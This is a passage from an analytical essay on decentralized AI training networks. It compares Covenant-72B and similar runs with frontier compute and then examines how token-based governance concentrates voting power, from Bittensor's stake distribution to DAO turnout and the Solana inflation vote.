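These are respectable results for a model trained on less text than either model it was compared with. But Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparisons are "not fully controlled", because the models differ in data, training recipe and how they divide up text. They attribute Covenant-72B's lower scores mainly to such differences, which could also explain its higher scores, especially since researchers had learned a lot about choosing training data since 2023.

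Covenant-72B took the lead on MMLU only in the final phase of training. Before that phase, which covered the last 14 billion text tokens, it scored 62.5%, below both rivals. The final phase used more carefully selected material, including instructions, code and mathematics, and raised the score to 67.1%. Finishing this way is normal practice, but the gain is evidence about the data and only weak evidence about training over the internet.

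A controlled comparison would train the same model on the same data in a data center. Sarfi and colleagues say this would have cost too much at 72 billion parameters. Their comparisons at up to 2 billion parameters and Pluralis's reference run are better controlled but use much smaller models. The scores show that about 17 contributors who needed no one's approval could train a working 72-billion-parameter model. They are weaker evidence that training this way did not reduce quality.

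### Who steered the run

Covenant AI made important training decisions during the run. When fewer contributors joined than planned, the team held the learning rate (the size of each training step) constant for 13,500 steps to extend the run. Later, when progress stalled, it cut the size of the outer step from 1 to 0.65. Contributors had little choice but to follow because of Gauntlet's checks. According to Templar, the team also shortened the time allowed for each round when contributors found ways to work faster.

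Somebody has to make such decisions, and a vote among 17 contributors every time the loss stopped falling would probably have produced a worse model. Covenant AI also worked separately from the network in the last stage of training, which turned the model into a chatbot.

A contributor who disliked these decisions could leave, but the organizers kept more contributors active than a round could use so that another would quickly replace anyone who left.

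### The cost of adding nodes

A decentralized run can waste compute in two ways. Its GPUs may stand idle while data moves, which the efficiency figures measure, and the model may learn less from each calculation because its copies drift apart. Epoch AI estimates that, because of this second problem, a DiLoCo run on eight nodes needs about 1.5 times as much compute as a run on one node to produce an equally good model.

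Epoch extends this "naively" to a factor of 6 at 10,000 nodes. The calculation assumes that every eightfold increase in the number of nodes, *N*, multiplies the cost by another 1.5:

cost factor = 1.5^(log₈ *N*)

This gives about 1.8 for 20 nodes, 3.8 for 1,000 and 6 for 10,000. The estimate for 20 extrapolates modestly from the measurements, but the one for 10,000 extrapolates more than a thousandfold and is little better than a guess.

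Sarfi and colleagues tested up to 32 nodes, which allows a partial check. The table shows the final loss of the 512-million-parameter model, using the best compression setting in each case. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69.

| Inner steps between exchanges | 8 nodes | 16 nodes | 32 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| 50 | 2.78 | 2.80 | 2.88 |
| 100 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

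With 15 inner steps, the penalty grows slowly as nodes are added. With 50 or 100, going from 16 nodes to 32 raises it more than going from 8 to 16. If that trend continued, Epoch's formula would be too optimistic for large networks on slow connections, which most need long gaps between exchanges. But SparseLoCo usually did better than DiLoCo in these tests, and the model tested was about 140 times smaller than Covenant-72B. Nobody has published a comparable test at Covenant-72B's size, so its true penalty could be well above or below 1.8.

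Epoch AI estimates from the developers' reported scores that the finished INTELLECT-1 model was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an ordinary model from about the same time that used a similar amount of compute. The quality penalty with up to 14 nodes was therefore probably not enormous, but one rough comparison can't show whether it was a factor of 1.2 or 2.

The penalty for this way of training depends on the number of nodes rather than the number of chips. Twenty sites count as 20 nodes whether each has eight GPUs or 8,000. Organizers who want the best model from a given stock of chips therefore have a reason to prefer a few large sites to thousands of small ones. Splitting the model's layers across nodes lets small contributors take part, but in the one large public run that did this with mostly consumer GPUs, Pluralis had to hold the first and last parts of the model itself.

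## How far the networks are from frontier scale

To start a frontier training run, a network would need far more machines than any has gathered, even if training over the internet did not reduce the model's quality. The gap can be measured by the amount of computation used to train a model, by the speed and electricity use of the machines, or by what the finished model can do.

### The compute gap

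Researchers usually estimate the compute used to train a language model by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens in its training text, and then by 6. Each parameter requires about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per token to process the text and four to work out how the parameter should change. For Covenant-72B, this gives 6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

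According to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be 100 times larger than the one that trained Grok 4, xAI's leading model of 2025, so Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The table applies the same formula to the other runs.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | How many times more Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 6.0 × 10²² | about 8,000 |
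| Consilience 40B | 2.9 × 10²³ | about 1,700 |
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B | 2.6 × 10²² | about 19,000 |
| LLaMA-2-70B (Meta, 2023, for comparison) | 8.4 × 10²³ | about 600 |

Pluralis-8B, the most recent of the four network runs, is the smallest, largely because Pluralis set out to use gaming cards rather than data-center servers.

The gap is probably now more than 1,000-fold. Public estimates of training compute for the leading closed models of 2026 are hard to find, but Epoch AI reports that the compute used in frontier runs has recently grown about fivefold a year. If that continued, the largest run a year after Grok 4 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B.

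Covenant AI claims the largest network run, but 0G Labs (2026), a company with its own blockchain, announced that it had trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025, using technology it developed with China Mobile. The size of a run also depends on how much text the model learns from. If a model with 107 billion parameters learned from only 10 billion tokens of text, it would have taken about a seventy-fifth of Covenant-72B's compute. 0G Labs also said that it was retraining the model in public and would release the weights and test results, which would make its claim much easier to check.

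### Power and speed

A full round of Covenant-72B's training used about 160 B200 GPUs. Epoch puts the power draw of a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs of the same generation at 132 kilowatts. At that rate, 160 GPUs draw about 0.3 megawatts, enough for roughly 240 households.

The largest AI data center in November 2026 had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). That is about 3,500 times as much. Amazon owns the New Carlisle site, and Anthropic uses it. Epoch expects about 80% of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, and an error of that size would hardly affect the comparison. But a data center can run many jobs at once, so its full capacity isn't necessarily available for a single model.

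Epoch also compared speeds in December 2025. It estimated that Templar, the largest active network it had found, was training at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could. This is probably too generous to the network. The settings that Lidin and colleagues published for Covenant-72B, which Templar was training at the time, give a much lower speed:

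1. In each step, a contributor processed 192 passages of 2,048 text tokens. Over 30 steps, that is about 11.8 million.
2. The 16.9 contributors accepted in an average round processed about 199 million between them.
3. Multiplying by 6 and by 72.7 billion parameters gives 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per round.
4. A round lasted 20 minutes and 70 seconds, so the average speed was about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second.

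On this calculation, Fairwater Atlanta was over 4,000 times faster. Epoch's figure for Templar is close to the theoretical peak speed of the GPUs involved, so Epoch may have left out the inefficiency discount it applied to Fairwater. A training run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 200 years at Covenant-72B's speed, compared with about three weeks at Fairwater if Fairwater did nothing else.

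### Whether the gap is closing

Epoch AI found that the compute of decentralized training projects had risen 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. If that continued while frontier runs grew fivefold a year, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year. Epoch calculates that the networks would then catch up in five and a half years, around the middle of 2031.

If *G* is the present gap and *n* and *f* are the yearly growth factors of the networks and the frontier, the catch-up time in years is

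*t* = ln *G* / ln(*n*/*f*).

Epoch's five and a half years corresponds to a gap of about 2,000. The answer depends far more on the growth rates than on the exact gap:

| Networks' yearly growth | Frontier's yearly growth | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | Years to close a gap of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20-fold | 5-fold | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 14-fold | 5-fold | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| 10-fold | 5-fold | 10 | 11 |
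| 20-fold | 3.3-fold | 3.8 | 4.2 |

The second row is included because a 600,000-fold rise over five full years averages about 14-fold a year, not 20-fold. The last row assumes that frontier runs grow only as fast as the largest data center, whose capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Past growth is a poor guide to future growth because the starting point was so low. Dividing the largest runs Epoch counted by the 600,000-fold growth gives a starting point of about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one good data-center chip can do in about 40 minutes. A few enthusiasts with servers could produce most of the growth since then. Another thousandfold increase would require funding for tens of thousands of data-center GPUs.

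Evidence from 2026 suggests that growth has already slowed. To sustain a 20-fold yearly rise from the top of Epoch's range, a network would need to complete a run of about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by December 2026, 25 times the compute of Covenant-72B. When the investor Jake Brukhman argued for these networks in late July, in Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), he cited Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B as the year's achievements. Neither was large enough to restore the trend, though a single larger run still could, because records of this kind move in jumps.

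Progress looks faster when measured in parameters. Clark (2025) predicted a distributed run of 70 to 100 billion parameters by December 2025, and Covenant-72B was in training by then. He had also counted INTELLECT-2 as confirming an earlier forecast of a 30-billion-parameter run, though Prime Intellect made that model by further training an existing one. Both forecasts were good, but a network can meet a parameter forecast without getting much closer to the frontier in compute.

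### How many machines a network could attract

Epoch AI doubts that slow connections will stop networks from growing. It estimates that stronger compression would let INTELLECT-1's method support runs about 64 times larger, and that having machines keep computing while they exchange updates would add a further factor of four. Together these would allow runs of about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thirtieth of Grok 4's total, and Epoch thinks other techniques could go further. It expects the shortage of machines to matter more, and it looked at three precedents for how many machines a network might gather.

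| Precedent | Size | Training it might support | Main weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding@home at its peak | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, similar to GPT-4 | Assumes that volunteers' machines would lose no time to slow connections |
| Bitcoin's mining infrastructure | About $30 billion | 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, from a gigawatt-scale site bought for the same money | Mining machines can't train models, so people would have to spend the money again |
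| All AI chips in use | 15.7 million H100-equivalents | No estimate | Most belong to companies with their own uses for them |

Bitcoin is the most hopeful precedent for the networks because it suggests that tokens can attract enough capital for a frontier training run. But the capital that Epoch attributes to the whole Bitcoin network would buy roughly one data center like the one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, which had passed a gigawatt by November 2026.

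The supply of idle chips is harder to judge. *Largest AI Data Center* gives a newer world total of 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. The largest data center in Epoch's list for May 2026, Meta's Prometheus, had about 760,000. To match it, a network would need nearly 4% of the world total, or about 13% of the chips that the five hyperscalers do not own. Some of these chips surely sit idle at times, but a training run needs them for weeks, and an owner who can rent them to a cloud customer has little reason to wait for a network.

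From the first two precedents, Epoch concludes that networks could grow enough to train on 50 to 5,000 times more compute, and that their present rate of growth could last 3 to 6 years. These figures are inconsistent, because at the present rate of 20-fold a year, a 5,000-fold rise takes only 2.8 years. The estimate of 3 to 6 years fits a rate of fourfold a year, which is how fast the gap with frontier runs would shrink. Even after the networks' training compute had risen 5,000-fold, frontier runs growing fivefold a year would still be about 16 times larger.

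This correction strengthens Epoch's conclusion that networks are unlikely to gather frontier amounts of compute this decade. Extrapolating the growth rates doesn't establish it, because networks would catch up only a few months after the decade ends, or within the decade if the frontier slowed down. The conclusion depends mainly on the judgment that nobody will supply a network with tens of billions of dollars' worth of suitable machines. Someone who expects a boom in token prices on the scale of Bitcoin's could reasonably disagree. But all compute networks' tokens together are worth about a quarter of Epoch's figure for Bitcoin's infrastructure, and the networks' customers spend far less.

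With equal compute, a decentralized network could still produce a worse model. Epoch's rough formula suggests that training across a thousand or so nodes takes about four times as much compute to reach the same quality. If so, catching up would take a year longer.

Brukhman draws a different conclusion from Epoch's growth rates, writing that "the question is no longer whether the gap will close, but when", and that the objections about feasibility, cost and scale have been overcome one after another. The feasibility objection has been overcome. On scale, he says that Pluralis trained its model on "thousands" of GPUs, but Avraham and colleagues report 330 contributor nodes over the whole run. He also says that network training has proved cheaper than training in data centers, and 0G Labs, citing *Forbes*, claims a saving of about 95%. Allen and colleagues found promising results for models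 of a few billion parameters, but no clear measurements of how costs change as the model grows and the machines spread out.

### How capable the models are

Clark wrote in *ImportAI 449* that people would have enjoyed using Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024, but that it is "a bit old fashioned in 2026" and a long way from the frontier. This is roughly what one would expect from its compute, which was a little over half that of LLaMA-2-70B, a 2023 model with similar scores.

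The chat version is easier to compare with products that people use. Lidin and colleagues tested it against the chat versions of LLaMA-2-70B and K2. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Covenant-72B-Chat | K2-Chat | LLaMA-2-70B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 40.9 | 45.4 | 35.2 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 63.9 | 79.0 | 52.2 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 26.3 | 19.1 | 10.7 |
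| BBH (difficult reasoning tasks) | 55.0 | 69.8 | 63.2 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 64.7 | 45.5 | 40.7 |

The results are mixed, with a large lead in following instructions and a large deficit in reasoning. They don't show how far Covenant-72B is from the models of 2026, because neither model it was compared with is recent. Covenant AI trained the chat version without examples of step-by-step reasoning, and on conversations of at most 8,192 tokens, perhaps 6,000 words. Many current models get much of their ability from reasoning training, so Covenant-72B probably falls short of them by more than its general knowledge suggests.

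INTELLECT-2 may well reason better than Covenant-72B, but it started from QwQ-32B, and most of the credit would belong to whoever paid to train that model. INTELLECT-2 is therefore much weaker evidence than Covenant-72B of what a network can build on its own.

The best open models don't come from networks either. Brukhman notes that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on some important benchmarks. Someone who wants a strong model outside the American labs' control can therefore download one that a single company trained. Brukhman responds that companies may stop giving such models away, because they cost enormous sums to make and almost nothing to copy. He points out that Alibaba has released three closed models in a row. If other companies follow, network-trained models would matter more, even if they stayed well behind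 the frontier.

### Whether smaller runs are enough

Proponents can also reply that a network doesn't need frontier compute to be useful, because developers keep finding ways to get better performance from the same amount of compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the yearly gain. Epoch found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain per year. Another group estimated threefold, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed fourfold.

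At those rates, it would take about five to seven years before a run the size of Covenant-72B's could produce a model as good as Grok 4, or three to five years for a run ten times larger. These estimates assume that the gains apply equally to small runs and to training over slow connections, which nobody has established.

Fair Observer reports Brukhman's argument that models specialized in biology, materials science or mathematics need expertise and good data more than a giant cluster. This argument is strong if the question is whether networks can make useful models. Clark can imagine phones and laptops running many network-trained models while the cloud runs proprietary ones. According to BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf*, he also regards decentralized training as a "political technology" because it lets people outside the largest companies take part.

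General efficiency gains do little to stop one company from pulling ahead. The company can use every published improvement too, along with any it keeps secret, and apply them to a thousand times more compute than the networks have. The gap between the best model and the next best matters most for the exclusive access to powerful AI that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe, and these gains leave that gap about the same.

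Efficiency does change what regulators can stop. Many proposals to monitor AI assume that dangerous models will need large data centers, which are easy to find. But the compute needed to reach a given level of ability will fall each year, so if that level is dangerous, a network will eventually be able to gather enough compute to reach it. Epoch AI notes that network training therefore limits the reach of such rules. A government might be able to halt the largest companies' training runs but not a slower run on a few thousand privately owned machines.

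### One company, many sites

Google DeepMind and Meta have also published significant research on training across distant machines, partly because the methods help them reuse older hardware and cope with breakdowns. Epoch AI thinks such large companies are unlikely to train over the public internet, since they can afford something better.

Epoch AI worked out what that might look like. Its hypothetical company wants 10 gigawatts for one training run, more than any single place in the United States could easily supply. The company builds data centers near 23 gas power plants with spare capacity, from Illinois to Georgia, and links them in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of its own optical fiber. It then trains a model with 72 trillion parameters, using ordinary synchronization at every step:

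1. The sites divide up each batch of 1.1 billion text tokens in proportion to their computing power.
2. To finish in 100 days, the run needs about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds.
3. At 16 bits per parameter, each update is about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits.
4. A link of 6 petabits per second, 12 million times faster than a 500 Mb/s home connection, carries this in 190 milliseconds. Travel time around the ring adds 24.
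5. Synchronization therefore lengthens a step by less than 5%, even if no computing happens in the meantime.

The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centers would cost to build. The company would also avoid the loss of quality that comes from exchanging updates less often. The run would use 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100,000 times as much as Covenant-72B.

The company could reduce the bandwidth it needs further by using the networks' own methods. If it synchronized once every 30 steps, as Covenant-72B's contributors did, it would need about 200 terabits per second, the capacity of a single transatlantic cable. The model would lose some quality, but the company could choose how much, unlike a network of home connections.

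Epoch believes that Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby buildings, and reports that Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model in two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large sites so that it can train models across them. Epoch still expects companies to prefer a single campus where they can get enough power, because it is simpler to run and permits are easier to arrange.

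One company would own all 23 sites in Epoch's design and could start or stop the run without asking anyone, even though the design would look more decentralized on a map than Covenant-72B's 17 or so contributors. Epoch AI already lists 17 data centers under Google DeepMind, some of them unfinished. Spreading a run across sites could even make its owner harder to stop, because if a utility or local government cut off one site, the company could in principle reroute the traffic and continue at the other 22.

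## Who holds the tokens and the votes

Someone has to decide when to change a network's rules, however many sites it runs on. If token holders decide, with votes weighted by their holdings, a few large holders could govern a network whose machines belong to thousands of people. The number needed depends on who owns the tokens, who votes, and who can vote with other people's tokens.

### Three measures of concentration

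The Gini coefficient measures inequality. It is 0 if everyone holds the same amount and close to 1 if one holder has nearly everything. For *n* holders with amounts *xᵢ* and an average of *x̄*, it is

*G* = Σᵢ Σⱼ |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| / (2*n*²*x̄*).

The Herfindahl index is the sum of the squares of the holders' shares, Σ *sᵢ*². If *n* holders have equal shares, it equals 1/*n*, so an index of 0.1 means tokens are as concentrated as if ten holders had equal shares. On a common antitrust scale, a market below 0.15 is unconcentrated and one at or above 0.25 is highly concentrated.

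The Nakamoto coefficient is the smallest number of holders who together control enough of a resource to decide an outcome. It is the most useful of the three for judging unilateral control, but it depends on how large a share the decision requires.

Suppose three holders have 30%, 25% and 10% of a network's tokens, and 35 others have 1% each. The two largest together hold a 55% majority. To reach two thirds, they also need the third holder and two of the small ones, so the Nakamoto coefficient is 2 for a majority and 5 for two thirds. The table shows how each measure changes with the circumstances.

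| | Gini | Herfindahl | Holders needed for a majority | Holders needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 holders vote | 0.58 | 0.17 | 2 | 5 |
| 962 people open wallets and leave them almost empty | 0.98 | 0.17 | 2 | 5 |
| Only the 30% holder, the 10% holder and four small holders vote | 0.65 | 0.52 | 1 | 1 |
| One person secretly owns both the 30% and the 25% wallet | 0.61 | 0.32 | 1 | 4 |
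| The 25% wallet belongs to an exchange, whose 25 equal customers cast their own votes | 0.37 | 0.11 | 13 | 29 |

In the second row, the Gini coefficient rises almost to its maximum even though nobody has gained or lost any power. A high Gini coefficient is therefore weak evidence that a few people are in control, especially on a blockchain, where anyone can open a wallet.

The third row shows the effect of low turnout. If a fraction *t* of the tokens votes, a little over *t*/2 of all tokens is enough for a majority. The last two rows show the effect of treating each wallet as one person. One person can have many wallets, which makes a network look less concentrated than it is, and one exchange wallet can hold many customers' tokens, which can make ownership look more concentrated than it is. The blockchain records the same balances in these two rows as in the first.

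### Bittensor's stake

Lui and Sun (2025) applied the first two of these measures to Bittensor in *Bittensor Protocol*, which they believe was the first large study of its kind. Both work for FLock.io, another decentralized AI company, so they had some interest in finding faults in a bigger rival. They obtained daily snapshots of every wallet's stake and income in all 64 active subnets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025, about 6.7 million records from 121,567 wallets. The table gives the median subnet's result on each measure.

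| | Stake, all wallets | Stake, validators only | Rewards, all wallets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Herfindahl index | 0.089 | 0.060 | 0.049 |
| Share of the top 1% of wallets | 90% | 66% | 24% |

The top 1% of wallets held less than half of the stake in only three subnets. But the Herfindahl index for validators is as low as it would be with about 17 equal validators, which counts as unconcentrated on the antitrust scale. The figures seem to conflict partly because most wallets belong to contributors, who don't need a large stake. Their wallets raise the Gini coefficient in the same way as the nearly empty wallets in the example.

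Validators are the more relevant group, and their concentration index ranged across subnets from 0.03, equivalent to about 30 equal validators, to 0.47, equivalent to about two. Someone who wanted to control a subnet's payments could have looked for a subnet near the top of this range.

Lui and Sun also calculated how many wallets would have to collude to control 51% of a subnet's stake. In more than half of the subnets, it took less than 1% of the wallets. This is alarming if a subnet has 200 wallets, since 1% is only two, but in a subnet of 20,000 it is 200. The largest subnets in the study had 10,000 to 20,000 wallets, though many of these had probably left, since the data cover nearly two years.

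Subnets with more wallets tended to be less concentrated (a correlation of −0.67 between the number of wallets and the Herfindahl index), as did older subnets (−0.59). The average index fell to about 0.08 after six months and then stopped falling. This is mildly encouraging, but older subnets have had more time to attract wallets, so the two correlations may partly reflect the same effect.

The study's other main finding is that stake predicts income much better than performance does. Among validators, the correlation between stake and rewards was 0.80 to 0.95, which is roughly what Yuma Consensus is designed to produce. Among contributors, it was 0.50 to 0.80. Contributors' rewards had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.30 with "trust", a score that reflects validators' opinion of their work.

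Lui and Sun conclude that rewards depend more on wealth than on quality. This doesn't follow for contributors, because the Yuma Consensus formula doesn't use their own stake. A contributor who earns a lot and keeps the tokens will end up with a large stake, so stake and income would be correlated even if nobody could buy a higher income.

The data also end the day before dynamic TAO took effect, a change that Lui and Sun expected to affect concentration substantially. Because TAO now counts for less inside a subnet than the subnet's own token, the wallets that dominated in early 2025 may not dominate now.

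### Turnout, and how few voters decide

Most research on token voting concerns decentralized autonomous organizations, whose token holders vote on such things as software changes and spending. In *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2024) combined records from Snapshot, a popular voting platform, with blockchain transactions. They found that participation in votes averages 6.3% and that the top tenth of voters hold 76.2% of the voting power. Both figures are often repeated, including by Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of blockchains and AI.

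The 76.2% is a share of votes cast, so it measures inequality only among holders who voted, and most did not. By comparison, Cong and colleagues put turnout in ordinary companies' shareholder votes at 70–80%. They found that the DAOs' top voters included core team members, institutional investors, firms that provide services to the DAOs and well-known community members. Their sample is mostly large DAOs, and smaller ones could be better or worse.

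The top tenth of voters can be a very small group. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) found that the average proposal at Compound, a lending service, attracted 71 voters, so the top tenth would be about seven. For 99 of the proposals, an average of only 3.25 voters was enough to reach the required turnout and pass the measure. *Blockchain Governance* (2024) calculated the smallest number of voters who could pass each proposal, which is the Nakamoto coefficient applied to votes instead of holdings. On the four platforms it covered, the top three or four voters usually had a majority. In a typical vote, holders used only about 5% of tokens, so a group with about 2.5% could have won.

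Turnout figures vary enormously, partly because researchers divide by different things:

- *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a review of earlier research, reports that only 1–2% of eligible voters took part in the latest votes analyzed.
- *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) found that less than 10% of all tokens, or 15% of those in circulation, took part in an average vote at Compound and Uniswap, a token exchange. Holders of 7.5% of the circulating tokens could have won.
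- *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* gives a turnout of 33% for Compound alone, and probably measures it against a smaller total.
- *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) found an average of about 64% in 14 DAOs on a blockchain called the Internet Computer, in data covering more than 3,000 proposals.

The last result is good evidence that token voting can have high turnout. But the Internet Computer lets holders delegate their votes in complex ways, which probably explains much of the difference. If most holders delegate to the same few people, turnout can be high even though few people make the decisions.

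*The Governance of Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2023) identified 66 DAOs in which owners, administrators, developers and other insiders held more than half of the votes on average. In one of them, insiders cast every vote on all 185 proposals. *Slaying the Dragon* gives the full sample as 872 DAOs, so in more than nine out of ten, insiders usually needed someone else's support to win.

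### Why votes collect in a few hands

One cause is when tokens are created. TAO has a cap of 21 million, and the network halves the rate at which it creates new tokens roughly every four years. Half of the total supply therefore went to people who took part before the first halving, when the network was much less well known. Later participants must earn a share of the other half or buy tokens. Where a company creates the tokens at the start, the important decision is how it allocates them. Gensyn's sale covered only 3% of its supply, so who receives the other 97% matters much more for control than who bought in the sale.

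Paying rewards in proportion to stake adds to the advantage of people who can afford to keep their tokens. Suppose a network has 100 tokens, holders stake 50 of them, and the network pays 10 new tokens to the stakers. Someone who staked 10 receives 2 and now has 12 out of 110, or 10.9%. Someone who kept 10 unstaked to buy compute now has 9.1%. Stakers' holdings stay in the same proportion to one another, so this rule alone doesn't give the largest staker an advantage over other stakers. But a contributor who has to sell tokens to pay for electricity will lose share to an investor who can leave everything staked.

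The other main causes are features that designers added for good reasons. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined the software of 48 active Ethereum DAOs with large treasuries, using blockchain data from 1 September 2025. None of the 48 runs an AI compute network, so the results apply to Akash or Bittensor only by analogy, but staking and delegation are common on AI networks too.

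In 36 of the 48 DAOs, holders must register a wallet before they can vote. This can exclude tokens that belong to the DAO's own treasury or that employees have not yet earned, but five DAOs allowed unearned tokens to be registered and one allowed treasury tokens. On average, only 21% of the tokens in outside hands were registered, and the share was more than half in just four of the 36 DAOs. Even if every registered holder voted, about a tenth of the tokens would be enough to decide an average vote.

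Some DAOs require voters to lock up, or stake, their tokens, because otherwise an attacker can buy or borrow tokens, win a vote, and then sell or return them. Cong and colleagues report that an attacker did this to Beanstalk, a currency project, in April 2022. The attacker used flash loans, which are taken out and repaid within a single transaction, to pass two proposals and drain about $181 million. Pahari and colleagues cite research in which 10 of 28 attacks on DAOs relied on buying tokens on the open market, and report that no DAO in their study that required staking had suffered such an attack.

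Locking up tokens is inconvenient, and some DAOs give full voting power only to people who do it for four years, so some companies now lock up tokens on their customers' behalf. The customer receives a substitute token that earns most of the income and can be sold at any time, and the company gets the vote. Convex, one of these companies, held 53% of the voting power at Curve, a large token exchange. Another company held 57% at Angle, and a third held 65% at Balancer. Locking had made it much harder for an outsider to seize these three DAOs, but an intermediary had gained a majority in each.

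Token holders who don't follow every proposal can delegate their votes to someone who does. This raises turnout but usually concentrates power, because a wallet can normally delegate only to one other wallet. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, delegation increased the ten largest voters' share of the vote by 19.5 percentage points. In about 40% of the DAOs that allow delegation, it made little difference because people rarely used it. The exception was 0x, where power was less concentrated because holders can divide their votes among several delegates.

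Many people leave their tokens with an exchange, which holds them in its own wallets. On average, exchanges held more than 10% of the tokens in outside hands. In 14 of the 36 DAOs that require registration, exchanges and automated lending or trading programs held more tokens than all the registered voters. Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022 but withdrew after a public outcry, saying the registration had been a mistake. A less visible company might have faced less pressure and kept the votes.

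### The Solana vote

A vote in August 2026 on Solana, the blockchain behind io.net and Nous Research's test network, shows how much custody can matter. The proposal would reduce the inflation of Solana's token, SOL, twice as quickly. It needed two thirds of the participating stake and got 67%, according to Protos' *Kraken tips Solana’s razor-thin inflation vote*. A validator run by the exchange Kraken, with 8.9 million SOL, switched from No to Yes near the end and cast about 90% of its stake in favor. If those votes had gone the other way, support would have been about 63.9%.

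These figures imply that voters cast roughly 260 million SOL, so Kraken's validator had only about 3.4% of the vote, too little to win if most other stakers had opposed the proposal. If Kraken had merely abstained, the proposal would have failed narrowly, at about 66%. But the vote was so close that any supporter with about 900,000 SOL could also have defeated the proposal by switching sides. Protos notes that the investment firm Galaxy and other late voters moved the total too.

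It isn't clear who made the decision. Protos attributes the switch to people with SOL staked at Kraken in one place and to the exchange itself in another. The validator split its vote, which would make sense if customers had some say. If they did, thousands of people were voting through one wallet, as in the last row of the first table; otherwise, a company decided a blockchain's monetary policy largely with other people's tokens.

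The voters were setting an inflation rate and had no power over the AI jobs on networks that use Solana. But an AI network that lets stakers vote on its rules would face the same risk if an exchange held many of its tokens. A small AI network would probably be at greater risk, because a few percent of Solana's stake could be worth more than all of the small network's tokens.

### Remedies, and the trouble with splitting

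Lui and Sun propose capping each wallet's counted stake at that of the wallet at the 88th percentile. When they applied this cap to past data, the median share of wallets needed for 51% control rose from 1–2% to about 20%. They considered the loss to large holders acceptable. Milder formulas, such as counting the square root or the logarithm of a stake, made such control only two or three times harder.

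The test assumes that large holders wouldn't respond to the cap. In the example with 38 holders, the 88th percentile is a holding of 1%, so the cap would make everyone's vote equal and a majority would take 20 people. But the largest holder could divide their 30% of the tokens among 30 wallets of 1% each. The other 37 holders would still have one vote each, so the largest would have 30 votes out of 67, or 45%, compared with 30% without a cap. If the second-largest holder did the same, the largest would fall to 33%. The cap would penalize only holders who didn't split their tokens, and if everyone split them, it would have no effect.

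On Bittensor, splitting a holding across validators takes some extra work because each added validator has to keep scoring contributors. That might deter a fairly small holder, but a large one could run many copies of the same scoring program and would have a strong incentive to do so if the cap were strict.

Quadratic voting has the same weakness. A voter pays *v*² tokens for *v* votes, so one vote costs 1 token and 100 votes cost 10,000. This lets people with strong views buy extra influence. Xia and colleagues describe a proof by Lalley and Weyl that, under certain conditions, only this pricing rule leads to efficient decisions. They also describe work showing that quadratic voting can do worse than ordinary voting when some people know more than others about a proposal's quality, because it can lead the better-informed to abstain.

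The proof is of little help if one person can pretend to be many. Someone with 10,000 tokens in one wallet gets 100 votes. If they split the tokens evenly among 100 wallets, each wallet holds 100 tokens and gets 10 votes, for a total of 1,000. In general, splitting a holding evenly among *m* wallets multiplies its votes by √*m*.

The difficulty applies to any formula that tries to restrain large wallets. If a wallet with *s* tokens has a voting weight of *f*(*s*), splitting never pays only if

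*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*) ≤ *f*(*a* + *b*)

for all holdings *a* and *b*. Caps, square roots and logarithms all violate this. Ordinary token voting satisfies it exactly, because ten wallets with one token each have the same weight as one wallet with ten. This is probably the best argument for ordinary token voting. It is unequal, but on a network that can't tell people apart, every more equal formula of this type can be gamed.

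Reputation is more promising, since a new wallet starts without any. If people earn votes by doing useful work and can't transfer them, dividing the work among ten wallets brings no extra votes. Xia and colleagues cite a comparison in which voting power was most centralized where it depended on tokens and less centralized where it depended on reputation, although participation was low everywhere. But people can still sell the keys to a wallet with a good reputation and, more importantly, someone has to decide what counts as useful work.

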